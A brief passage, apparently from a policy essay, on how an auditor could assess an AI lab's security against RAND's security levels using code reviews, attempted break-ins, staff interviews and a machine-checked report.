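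The auditor would also need to use code reviews, attempted break-ins and staff interviews to assess the 25 attacks that access checks don't cover. RAND says its levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so an auditor would have to judge whether the lab's measures work together rather than tick off a list. With a machine-checked report, the auditor wouldn't have to read thousands of policies and would have more time for these assessments.
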